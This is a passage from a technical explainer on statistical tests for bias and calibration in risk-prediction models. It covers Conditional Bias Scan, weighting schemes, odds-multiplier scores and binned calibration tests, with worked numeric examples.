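Now suppose that only 45 of the 100 protected-group members with long records had the outcome. CBS's expected count would still be 60, because nothing in the comparison group has changed. The shortfall of 15 would suggest that a prediction of 0.35 corresponds to a lower risk for these people than for comparison-group members with the same record.

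The weights make no difference if the event model can fit a separate rate for each type of record. Everyone with the same record has the same weight, so the model predicts 0.60 and 0.20 with or without weighting. The weights matter when the model is too simple to do this. For example, a model that ignored records would predict 0.30 for everyone without weights and 0.40 with them. The weighted model gets the protected group's total of 80 right, but it predicts 40 outcomes among people with long records and 40 among people with none, when the actual numbers were 60 and 20. An auditor who searched subgroups for bias would then report a bias that doesn't exist.

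### Two records for each prediction

When an auditor tests predicted probabilities for separation, the event is a number such as 0.6, but logistic regression normally needs events of 0 or 1. Linear regression can handle 0.6 but could produce expected values below 0 or above 1. Boxer and colleagues instead enter each comparison-group member twice, with the same covariates and outcome in both records. If the person has weight w and predicted probability P, the first record has the label 1 and weight wP, and the second has the label 0 and weight w(1 − P).

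For example, take two comparison-group members with the same covariates, neither of whom had the outcome. Both have a weight of 2, and their predicted probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. Their records labeled 1 have weights of 1.2 and 0.2, and their records labeled 0 have weights of 0.8 and 1.8. If the model fits a single value m to these people, it chooses the m that maximizes

1.4 log m + 2.6 log(1 − m),

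which is 1.4/4 = 0.35, the average of 0.6 and 0.1. A matching member of the protected group who received 0.5 and did not have the outcome would therefore be 0.15 above the expected value.

### Choosing the covariates

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes in choosing what to hold fixed. Omitted-variable bias occurs when the data lack something that legitimately affects the decision and is associated with the group. If loan officers consider an applicant's payment history but the data don't include it, an audit can find discrimination where there is none. Included-variable bias occurs when the auditor holds fixed something that has no legitimate role in the decision, which can hide real discrimination. An example is holding vocal register fixed in a test for bias between men and women.

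The legal scholar Ian Ayres points out that holding education fixed would be this kind of mistake in a case like *Griggs*, because the diploma requirement was itself the practice in question. Zip codes are a harder case because they can both help predict risk and be closely associated with race.

Sorting covariates into ranges can also cause omitted-variable bias. An audit that uses the range "under 25" matches people aged 18 with people aged 24. If members of the protected group in this range are younger on average than the other people in it, and the model predicts more risk for younger people, the audit will attribute an effect of age to group membership.

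To test decisions for bias, Jung and colleagues suggest holding only risk fixed. Their method estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including group membership, then compares how often decision-makers act against people in different groups who have the same estimated risk. An inaccurate estimate of risk would distort this comparison. The method also checks how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. This disparity was substantially larger than the one from a regression that held all the covariates fixed.

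CBS lets an auditor use one set of covariates to estimate expected values and another to define subgroups, although Boxer and colleagues used the same set for both. An auditor could leave education out of the first set, so that it doesn't count as a legitimate reason for a difference, and still search for bias among people without a diploma.

### When the covariates fix the prediction

If a model applies the same formula to both groups and uses only covariates that the auditor holds fixed, matched people have equal predicted probabilities, so the conditional separation test cannot detect bias, however unreasonable the formula is. The bank in the earlier example that predicted default from zip code alone would pass if the auditor matched applicants by zip code, even if it rejected nearly every black applicant.

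The conditional sufficiency test can still find differences, but they don't depend on the model's predictions. Holding the covariates fixed also fixes the prediction, so the condition Y ⊥ A | P, X reduces to Y ⊥ A | X. The test then measures only whether outcomes differ by group among people with the same covariates. In the prior-offences example, it finds no difference whether the model uses the records or ignores them. It would also find none if a model predicted 0.2 for people with long records and 0.6 for people with none.

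A related theorem in Boxer and colleagues' appendix covers cases where matched people in the two groups have the same outcome rate. It states that conditional sufficiency can then fail only if the prediction is associated with the outcome among people with the same covariates. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the prediction is not associated with the outcome once the covariates are known. By assumption, the group isn't either. Boxer and colleagues infer that knowing both the prediction and the group doesn't help predict the outcome. The group therefore doesn't help someone who already knows the prediction, so conditional sufficiency holds.

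The inference in the middle of this proof needs an extra condition, because two variables can be informative together even if neither is informative alone. Suppose each group has 100 people with the same covariates, and half of each group receives a predicted probability of 0.6 and half 0.4. The table shows how many people have the outcome.

| | Received 0.6 | Received 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
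| Protected group | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Comparison group | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Both groups | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The outcome rate is 0.5 in each group and at each prediction, yet conditional sufficiency fails. The proof is valid if the prediction is uninformative within each group, which is always true when the covariates determine the prediction.

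Boxer and colleagues needed this result to design their simulations. Each simulated defendant's true log-odds included a random term that was available to the classifier but not to the audit. When they reduced this term to nearly zero, the sufficiency tests became much less accurate at finding a subgroup whose predictions had been artificially raised. An auditor should therefore check how much predictions vary among people with the same covariates before treating a "no bias detected" result as evidence about the model.

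### Misspecified models

CBS gives accurate expected values only if its models of group membership and of the event both have roughly the right form. For example, suppose being young and having a long record together raise the log-odds of the event by more than the sum of their separate effects. A logistic regression without a term for the combination will predict too few events among young people with long records, and the audit may report the difference as bias.

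Errors can also hide a real bias. Boxer and colleagues found in simulations that adding a lot of random noise to the predictions made the sufficiency tests worse at finding a subgroup with raised predictions. They suspect their regression underestimated how strongly predictions were related to outcomes in the comparison group. Raising a subgroup's predictions then barely raised its expected outcome rate, so the observed rate no longer seemed low. Part of this weaker relationship may be real, because noisier predictions are less informative about outcomes.

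Boxer and colleagues recommend checking the expected values and, if necessary, using a more flexible model, recalibrating its probabilities or using doubly robust estimation. Doubly robust estimates of an average remain accurate if either the propensity model or the event model is right. An auditor can also set aside some comparison-group members, fit the event model to the rest, and compare expected and observed events among those set aside. These people all belong to the same group, so a systematic difference in some subgroup would indicate an error in the model.

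No method can avoid such assumptions when predictions can take any value between 0 and 1. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, study conditional independence tests where the variable held fixed is continuous. They prove that if a test has at most a 5 percent false alarm rate for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any given violation. In a sufficiency audit with continuous predictions, almost no two people have exactly the same prediction, so the auditor has to assume something about how outcome rates change between nearby predictions.

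The theorem doesn't apply if the variables held fixed have only a few possible values, because an auditor can test each combination separately and combine the results. An auditor could in principle do this with the ten COMPAS scores and covariates sorted into ranges, although many combinations would have few people.

For continuous variables, Shah and Peters propose a test with weaker requirements. To test conditional sufficiency, an auditor fits one model of the outcome and another of group membership, both using the prediction and the covariates, and then checks whether their errors are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of people, so neither model has to be very accurate. But because the test uses a single overall correlation, opposite biases in two subgroups can cancel out.

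### Too few comparable people

The weight e/(1 − e) is 1 for a propensity score of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. A few comparison-group members who closely resemble the protected group can therefore dominate the estimate. If the comparison group has no such people, the event model has to extrapolate from people who are less similar. When Boxer and colleagues treated men as the protected group in the COMPAS data, one test selected seven Native American men aged 25 or over, and the matching comparison subgroup had only two women.

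Li and Li give an example from a 2009 survey of medical spending, with 9,830 white and 1,446 Asian adults. They used the same type of weight to make the Asian adults resemble the white adults in health, age, sex and marital status. The weighting failed to balance several covariates, and the largest remaining difference was close to one standard deviation, when the usual limit is 0.1. After weighting, white adults spent an estimated $2,310 more, but the standard error was $1,054.

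Li and Li recommend overlap weights, which weight each person by the estimated probability of belonging to the other group. If e is the estimated probability of belonging to the protected group, protected-group members receive a weight of 1 − e and comparison-group members receive e, so no weight exceeds 1. If the propensity model is a logistic regression, the weighted average of each of its covariates is exactly the same in both groups. In the survey, these weights gave a difference of $1,227 with a standard error of $220.

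The two estimates differ in precision and also describe different populations. Overlap weights emphasize people who could plausibly belong to either group. In an audit, they would give little influence to members of the protected group who have few counterparts in the other group, and the model might be treating those people badly. An auditor should report how many people this affects, because the data provide little evidence about bias against them.

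### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues use similar weights to compare a model's performance between groups. They choose a performance measure m, such as squared error, and something to hold fixed, V, which can be the covariates, the outcome or the prediction. They then weight everyone in the data, including the group under examination, by w = Pr(A = 1 | V). This gives the whole population the same distribution of V as the protected group. The test statistic is the group's actual average performance minus the weighted average for the population:

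T = E[m(P, Y) | A = 1] − E[w m(P, Y)] / E[w].

If the prediction and the outcome are jointly independent of the group given V, T is zero. A value of T further from zero than chance would explain is therefore evidence against conditional independence given V. T tests sufficiency when V is the prediction and separation when V is the outcome. When V is the covariates and the model uses only those, T tests whether the outcome is independent of the group among people with the same covariates.

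In the prior-offences example, the choice changes the result. If the model predicts 0.35 for everyone, the average squared error in the protected group is 0.4 × 0.65² + 0.6 × 0.35² = 0.2425.

| Held fixed | Weighted average for the population | T |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.2425 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0.2425 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.2275 | 0.0150 |

Only the last test finds a difference, because this model satisfies separation and conditional sufficiency but violates sufficiency.

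Pfohl and colleagues used census data to compare a model predicting income with one predicting enrollment in public health insurance. They found that differences in covariates explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups for the income model than for the insurance model. This suggests that race and ethnicity were more informative about insurance than about income once the other covariates were known.

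These weights never exceed 1, so a few people can't dominate the average as they can in CBS. Pfohl and colleagues note that the weight CBS uses, the ratio of two groups' probabilities, can give unstable results. But their method compares the protected group with a population that includes it, which makes differences smaller. The squared error in the comparison group is 0.2125, so the full difference between the groups is 0.03, twice the value of T in the table.

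This matters most when the covariates nearly reveal which group a person belongs to. Members of the protected group then have weights close to 1 and everyone else has weights close to 0, so the weighted population is almost identical to the protected group. T will therefore be close to zero even if the model performs much worse for that group.

A value of zero also doesn't show that a model is good. A useless model that ignores group membership can pass when the covariates are held fixed, as the model that gave everyone 0.35 did. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's unweighted performance alongside the weighted results.

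## Testing sufficiency by adjusting the predicted odds

Once each member of a subgroup has an expected probability, an auditor can check whether multiplying all their odds by a single number would make the recorded outcomes more likely. The earlier worked test did this for 100 people who all had a prediction of 0.3. The method also works when expected probabilities differ from person to person, but it detects only some kinds of error.

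### The likelihood ratio for one subgroup

Let pᵢ be person i's expected probability under no bias and yᵢ their outcome. As in the earlier test, the null hypothesis is that every pᵢ is correct, and the alternative multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor q, so person i's probability becomes qpᵢ/(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ). For someone who had the outcome, this is q/(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ) times the original probability. For someone who did not, the probability of not having it changes from 1 − pᵢ to (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ), which is 1/(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ) times the original. Multiplying these ratios over everyone in the subgroup and taking the logarithm gives the earlier formula for the score, with F standing for score(S):

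F = max over q of [ log q · Σyᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ) ].

Zhang and Neill introduced this score to test calibration. Boxer and colleagues use it in both of their sufficiency tests, but replace the model's predictions with expected values from the comparison group.

The subgroup had fewer outcomes than expected if the best q is below 1, and more if it is above 1. An auditor concerned about only one direction can restrict q to that side of 1. In their COMPAS audit, Boxer and colleagues allowed only values below 1 in the sufficiency tests, because overstated risk is what harms a defendant. With that restriction, F is also zero whenever the subgroup reoffended more than expected, so an F of zero doesn't mean that the observed and expected rates were equal.

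For a single large subgroup chosen in advance, 2F approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the null hypothesis is true and q can take any positive value. The p-value is then below 0.05 when F exceeds 1.92. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 people had the outcome instead of the expected 30, F was 2.26. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.034, close to the exact 0.037. An auditor who searches through many subgroups to choose one needs a higher threshold for F.

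### Why equality gives a score of zero

If q = 1, every adjusted probability equals the original one, and both terms in the brackets are zero. The maximum can therefore never be negative. To find where it lies, consider how the bracketed expression changes as log q increases. Its slope is

Σyᵢ − Σ qpᵢ/(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ),

the observed number of outcomes minus the sum of the adjusted probabilities. Raising q raises every adjusted probability (as long as each pᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1), so the slope falls steadily and the expression has a single peak. The peak is where the adjusted probabilities add up to the observed number of outcomes.

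At q = 1, the slope is Σyᵢ − Σpᵢ. If the two totals are equal, the slope is zero, the peak is at q = 1, and F = 0. If they differ, the peak is at some other q and is higher than zero. F is therefore zero exactly when the observed outcomes add up to the expected probabilities. (If everyone or no one in the subgroup had the outcome, the expression has no peak at a finite positive q, but it approaches a positive limit, which serves as F.)

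Boxer and colleagues describe the expression as concave in q. It is actually concave in log q, but this makes no difference to the test, which needs only a single peak.

A score of zero means that no common multiplier fits the outcomes better than the unadjusted expected probabilities. Chance almost always produces a small positive score, and a small score is weak evidence of equality if the subgroup is small. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, in discussing tests of sufficiency for insurance premiums, that failing to reject the null hypothesis usually means only that the data provide too little evidence of a difference.

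An auditor can work out in advance how much data the test needs. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, give a formula for the number of people required to detect an average error of δ with 80 percent probability at the 0.05 level:

n ≥ 7.85 × (average of p(1 − p)) / δ².

For a prediction of 0.3, this is about 165 people for an error of ten percentage points and about 660 for an error of five.

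The test must also use outcomes that the model wasn't trained on. A logistic regression with an intercept always predicts exactly as many outcomes in its training data as occurred. Testing its predictions on all of that data therefore gives F = 0, however badly the model performs on other data. If the model uses group membership as an input, F is also zero within each group.

### Errors that cancel

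Because F depends on totals, errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in this example.

| Expected probability | People | Expected outcomes | Observed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The observed and expected totals match, so F = 0. But when the auditor tests the two rows separately, each scores about 2.8, with a best q of 1.71 in the first row and 0.58 in the second. If the expected probabilities are the comparison group's rates, sufficiency fails at both predicted values, but the single test of all 200 people does not detect either failure.

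Zhang and Neill found a similar pattern in data on credit delinquency. In one subgroup, the predicted and observed rates were both 61 percent, but the classifier made far more errors than its predictions implied because it was overconfident about both low-risk and high-risk customers.

One remedy is to use the prediction to define subgroups, so that q can differ between low and high predictions. Zhang and Neill did this with COMPAS scores. One subgroup they found was women charged with misdemeanors whose scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. But testing more subgroups makes chance findings more likely.

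### A violation that one multiplier describes exactly

In the altered two-value example, separation held but sufficiency failed. The comparison group's odds of the outcome were 7/13 of the protected group's at both predictions. To test for this difference in odds, an auditor can use the protected group's outcome rates, 0.8 and 0.2, as the expected probabilities for the comparison group.

| Prediction | People in the comparison group | Expected outcomes | Observed outcomes | Adjusted probability |
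|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 410 | 328 | 280 | 0.683 |
| 0.2 | 590 | 118 | 70 | 0.119 |
| Total | 1,000 | 446 | 350 | |

The best q is 7/13, because the adjusted probabilities then add up to 280 + 70 = 350. The score is

F = 350 log(7/13) − 410 log(0.2 + 0.8 × 7/13) − 590 log(0.8 + 0.2 × 7/13)
≈ −216.66 + 188.93 + 57.14 ≈ 29.4.

Boxer and colleagues' method works in the other direction, testing the protected group against rates from the comparison group. The best q is then 13/7, and F is about 30.7.

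With 100 people and the same rates, q would still be 7/13 but F would be only 2.9. An auditor should therefore report both q, which measures the size of the error, and F, which measures the evidence for it.

Medical researchers often report the ratio of observed to expected cases instead, as in *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2019). This ratio equals 1 exactly when F is zero. In the example, it is 350/446, or 0.78, for the whole comparison group, but 0.85 at the higher prediction and 0.59 at the lower. The odds multiplier is the same at both predictions, so it describes this violation more simply.

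The score of 29.4 overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if 0.8 and 0.2 were exact, although they come from a sample of 1,000 people. A likelihood ratio that allows for chance variation in both groups gives a score of 14.9. The evidence here is overwhelming either way, but in a borderline case, halving the score could change the conclusion. A score of 2.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.025, while a score of 1.25 corresponds to 0.11.

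### Using the multiplier as a repair

A developer can also use q to correct the model. In the altered example, multiplying the comparison group's odds by 7/13 restores calibration, and repeating the test gives F = 0. But the correction breaks separation, because the two groups' average predictions are no longer equal for either outcome.

| Average prediction | Protected group | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
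|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| People without the outcome | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The repair changes decisions at some cut-offs but not others. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags the same people as before, so the error rates remain equal between the groups. With a cut-off of 0.7, it no longer flags anyone in the comparison group.

Zhang and Neill estimated the effect of such a repair in the credit data. Their scan found a subgroup of 825 accounts, about 1.7 percent of the total. The holders used more of their credit limit than the median customer and had, on separate occasions, made payments 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days and at least 90 days late. A lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, predicted a delinquency rate of 0.90 for these accounts, but the actual rate was 0.79. If every account in the subgroup had received the average prediction,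 the best q would be about 0.42. Before any adjustment, the subgroup made up 470 of the 496 customers in the riskiest 1 percent. A constant adjustment to the subgroup's odds reduced that number to 286.

A multiplier estimated on the same data used to find a subgroup is likely to be too extreme, because the search tends to select subgroups where chance has exaggerated the error. When Zhang and Neill set aside half of each dataset, the significant subgroups had smaller errors in that half, though in the same direction. A developer should therefore estimate q on data that was not used in the search.

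### Regression tests of differential prediction

Psychologists tested for sufficiency decades before anyone applied the term to machine learning. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) asked whether the SAT, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades equally well for black and white students. She called a test biased against a group if a regression line fitted to everyone gave predictions that were consistently too low for that group, and biased in its favor if they were consistently too high. At two of the three colleges she studied, the regression lines for black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

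This approach became known as the study of differential prediction. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, applied it at 13 institutions, focusing on whether a prediction rule suited to white students would underestimate black students' grades. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that later and larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades.

Critics of Cleary's definition, including Robert Thorndike, objected that it ignored the different error rates that arise when groups have different base rates. Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. These exceptions closely resemble those in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem,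 which came 45 years later.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent test is a logistic regression. Let L be the log-odds of the prediction. The auditor fits

log-odds of the outcome = a + bL + cA + dAL,

where A is 1 for the protected group and 0 for the comparison group. The coefficients a and b describe how outcomes relate to predictions in the comparison group, so errors that both groups share don't count as bias. Sufficiency requires c and d to be zero. If only d is zero, the protected group's odds differ from the comparison group's by the same factor at every prediction, and that factor is the exponential of c. In the altered two-value example, c is log(13/7), or 0.62, and d is zero. The likelihood ratio for adding both terms is the 14.9 given above, because the regression estimates both groups' rates.

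The interaction term d can detect errors that cancel in F. Suppose the 200 people in the cancellation example belong to the protected group, and the comparison group has 20 outcomes among 100 people with a prediction of 0.2 and 80 among 100 people with a prediction of 0.8. Then c is zero, and d is −0.39 because outcomes rise less steeply with the prediction in the protected group. The p-value is 0.021 for d alone and 0.069 for c and d together, so an auditor who did not plan to test the slope separately would have only weak evidence of bias.

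An auditor can also test one group's calibration by fitting an intercept and a slope to its predicted log-odds. The null hypothesis is an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls this the unreliability test, and *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes with more than two categories. The odds-multiplier test is the special case in which the slope stays at 1. In the cancellation example, the fitted slope is 0.61 and the p-value is 0.004, if the expected probabilities are exact.

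Both regressions assume that log-odds are related by a straight line, so they can miss errors that follow a curve. Suppose 200 people receive each of three predictions:

| Prediction | Expected outcomes | Observed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 170 |

The best-fitting intercept is exactly 0 and the best-fitting slope is 1, so the calibration test gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of zero. If the comparison group's outcomes match the predictions, c and d are also zero.

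### Binned tests

A binned test can detect the curved error because it examines each range of predictions separately. The best-known version, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, sorts people by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and compares observed with expected outcomes in each. The statistic adds up

(observed − expected)² / [np(1 − p)]

over the groups, where n is the number of people in a group and p is their average prediction. In the three-value example this gives 3.125 + 8 + 3.125 = 14.25. With three degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.003.

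This flexibility makes the binned test less sensitive to simple errors, because its many degrees of freedom limit its power, as Brentnall and Cuzick point out. With one degree of freedom, a chi-squared statistic is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 3.84, but with ten it must exceed 18.3. The odds-multiplier test is therefore more likely than the binned test to detect that a model's odds are all wrong by the same factor. Brentnall and Cuzick add that a binned test will reject almost any model if the sample is large enough, and that the result does not directly show where the errors are.

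Tests that sort people by prediction also miss errors that cancel out among people with the same prediction, however many bins they use. In an earlier example, 100 men and 100 women all received 0.4, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women had the outcome. Everyone is in the same bin, with 80 outcomes expected and 80 observed. Ebrahim and colleagues prove that, for small errors of this kind in new data, such tests are no more likely to reject the model than if it were correct.

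They divide a model's errors into four kinds and give the simplest repair for each. The table applies this division to the invented examples and shows which tests detect each kind of error.

| Error | Odds multiplier | Intercept and slope | Bins | Simplest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds wrong by one factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiply the odds by q |
| Predictions too extreme, totals correct | No | Yes | Yes | Change the intercept and slope |
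| Errors that follow a curve | No | No | Yes | Fit a curve to the predictions |
| Opposite errors among people with the same prediction | No | No | No | Revise the model using covariates |

An auditor has to use the covariates to detect the last kind of error. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated validation samples of 1,000 people in which the model left out an interaction, a threshold or a U-shaped effect. Their procedure, which includes tests based on covariates, detected these errors in 96 to 100 percent of samples, compared with 46 to 58 percent for the binned Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected that many only because the errors were partly related to the predictions.

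They also developed a model of hospital death on patients with acute diagnoses and applied it to patients with chronic ones. It predicted a death rate of 40.0 percent, but the actual rate was 10.4 percent. After they corrected the intercept using half of the chronic patients, the calibration curve for the other half was close to the diagonal, but the covariate tests still found errors among patients with similar predictions (p = 0.001).

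Auditors also use bins to compare groups directly. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) sorted predictions of reoffending into ten bins and compared the outcome rates of black and white defendants with a chi-squared test. Gradient boosting passed the test, but three other types of model failed. This method can produce false alarms for two reasons. A chi-squared goodness-of-fit test treats one group's rates as exact, which overstates the evidence just as F can. The groups can also have different average predictions within a bin. If the protected group averages 0.28 in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 and the comparison group averages 0.22, their outcome rates will differ even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

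### Gaps in calibration error

Many audits reduce each group's calibration curve to one number and compare that number between groups. Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between predictions and outcome rates across bins, weighted by the number of people in each bin. The integrated calibration index does the same with a smooth curve instead of bins.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of the error. Suppose everyone receives a predicted probability of 0.5, and the outcome rate is 0.6 in the protected group and 0.4 in the comparison group. Both groups have a calibration error of 0.10, so the gap between their calibration errors is zero. But sufficiency fails, because the groups' outcome rates differ by 20 percentage points at the same prediction. The protected group's odds of the outcome are 2.25 times the comparison group's.

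The opposite mistake occurs when the groups differ in size. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain that chance deviations above and below the diagonal both count as positive errors, so they add up instead of canceling. If a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, the observed rate will still differ from it by about 0.040 on average in a group of 100 people, but by only 0.004 in a group of 10,000. An auditor who compared these numbers would wrongly conclude that the model is worse for the smaller group.

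They measured this effect with data from a trial of heart attack patients. They fitted a model to 8,830 patients and evaluated it on random samples of different sizes from the other 32,000. The model's average calibration error was 0.0130 in samples of 500 and 0.0044 in the full 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an error of about 0.0120 in the samples of 500.

Their most effective correction shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the reduced errors plus chance variation would produce the observed average. This reduced the figures to 0.0067 and 0.0039. It removes much but not all of the bias, so comparing a small group with a large one can still mislead.

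### False gaps from tied scores

The order of the rows in a data file can create an apparent difference between subgroups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) studies software that estimates the probability that an image of a face is fake. An earlier version of the paper reported significant differences in calibration error by gender, age and skin appearance, but these came from how the calculation handled tied scores.

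The calculation sorted images by score and divided them into 15 bins of equal size. But the scores had been recalibrated with isotonic regression, which often gives many cases the same value. The sorting program kept tied images in their original order, and the data listed real and fake images separately. Most bins therefore contained only real images or only fake ones.

In one case, every image had a score of 0.838, and 83.0 percent of the images were fake, so the true calibration error was 0.008. But all but one bin contained only real images or only fake ones. A bin of real images has an apparent error of 0.838, and a bin of fake images has one of 0.162. Weighted by the number of images, these average 0.277. The calculated error was 0.268 because one bin contained both kinds.

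The size of this false error depends on the base rate. If everyone in a group receives the group's true base rate b, the calculation gives approximately 2b(1 − b) instead of zero. For two groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.35, the results would be 0.50 and 0.455, a gap of 0.045 even though the predictions are perfectly calibrated for both groups.

Biswas corrected the calculation by breaking ties at random. The error for middle-aged people, the worst-scoring subgroup, fell from 0.115 to 0.066, and the confidence interval for every gap between subgroups then included zero. These intervals don't rule out real differences, because the images showed only 70 people. For age, the estimated gap between the worst subgroup and the full sample was 0.045, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.062.

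The same mistake could happen with COMPAS scores, since thousands of defendants share ten values. An auditor can avoid it by using one bin for each score. The odds-multiplier test doesn't have this problem, because F is calculated from sums over people, so their order doesn't matter.

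## Testing separation among people with the same outcome

To test separation, an auditor swaps the roles of the outcome and prediction columns in the audit table, comparing the predictions of people who had the same outcome. For example, the auditor checks whether, among defendants who did not reoffend, members of the protected group received higher predictions than members of the comparison group.

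### Comparing average predictions

The simplest check takes the difference in average prediction between the groups, once for each outcome. In the two-value example, where the model gave everyone 0.8 or 0.2, the results are:

| | Protected group | Comparison group | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not have the outcome | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Had the outcome | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

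The interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s is the standard deviation of a group's predictions and n is the number of people in that group. Among people without the outcome, the two groups have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.16 and have 500 and 650 people, so the standard error is 0.012.

Software can also estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing people at random from the data many times and recalculating the difference each time. *Fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a package that does this. Its example is a model that predicts death within 28 days for hospital patients with respiratory failure. Among patients who survived, the average prediction was 0.15 for women and 0.10 for men, a difference of 0.05 with an interval from 0.03 to 0.07. Among patients who died, the average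 was 0.46 for women and 0.37 for men, a difference of 0.09 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.14.

Separation concerns both outcomes, so an auditor may test each one separately, which gives two chances of a false alarm. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* therefore requires a p-value below 0.025 in each test, instead of 0.05, to report a violation. It compared error rates between black and white defendants, and every model failed at least one of the two tests, including the gradient boosting model that had passed the paper's test of sufficiency.

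*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) tests both averages at once for logistic models. The test statistic measures how far people's recorded attributes would have to move to make the average predictions equal, with everyone's group and outcome unchanged. The closest dataset with equal averages also helps the auditor see which attributes produce the gap.

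A statistically significant difference can be small. If the standard deviation is 0.24 and each group has 100,000 people with a given outcome, a difference of 0.003 is significant, though it would rarely change a decision. Reporting the interval as well as the p-value shows readers how small the difference is.

### The log-odds shift test

Conditional Bias Scan (CBS) compares each person with an individual expected value instead of comparing two group averages. For a member of the protected group with prediction Pᵢ, let P̂ᵢ be the prediction expected under no bias, estimated from comparison-group members with the same outcome and similar covariates. Boxer and colleagues take the difference in log-odds:

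Δᵢ = log[Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)] − log[P̂ᵢ/(1 − P̂ᵢ)].

The null hypothesis is that these differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The alternative is that their mean is some other number μ. For one person, the log-likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses is

[Δᵢ² − (Δᵢ − μ)²]/(2σ²) = (2μΔᵢ − μ²)/(2σ²).

Adding this up over the n people in a subgroup gives the score

F = max over μ of [2μ ΣΔᵢ − nμ²]/(2σ²).

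The expression in brackets peaks when μ equals the average difference, ΣΔᵢ/n. Substituting that value gives

F = (ΣΔᵢ)²/(2nσ²).

The score is therefore zero exactly when the differences sum to zero. If μ may take either sign, 2F is the square of the ratio of the average difference to its standard error, σ/√n. For one large subgroup chosen in advance, the threshold for F at the 0.05 significance level is 1.92, as in the sufficiency test.

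In the two-value example without covariates, the expected prediction for someone who did not have the outcome is the comparison group's average, 0.246, whose log-odds are −1.12. The log-odds are 2.51 above this for the 100 protected-group members who received 0.8 and 0.27 below it for the 400 who received 0.2, so the average difference is 0.29. If the auditor takes σ from the comparison group, where the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.74, F is about 38. If the auditor takes it from the protected group, where it is 1.11, F is about 17. The conclusion is the same here, but in a borderline case it could depend on how the auditor sets σ.

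The log-odds scale also gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. A few very low or very high predictions can therefore dominate the sum, and a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 makes the sum infinite unless the auditor first changes that prediction to a value slightly above 0 or below 1.

### An offset between identical groups

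The average of the log-odds of several predictions generally differs from the log-odds of their average. CBS estimates the expected value as an average probability and then converts it to log-odds, so the differences can have a nonzero average even when there is no bias.

The protected group in the two-value example shows the size of this offset. Among its members without the outcome, 20 percent received 0.8 and 80 percent received 0.2, so their average log-odds are 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 1.39 = −0.83. Their average prediction is 0.32, which has log-odds of −0.75. If the comparison group had the same predictions, everyone's expected value would be 0.32, and the average difference would be −0.08 instead of zero. With σ at 1.11, F would be 1.2 for 500 people and 12.4 for 5,000. A large audit that used the 1.92 threshold would therefore report a difference between groups with identical predictions.

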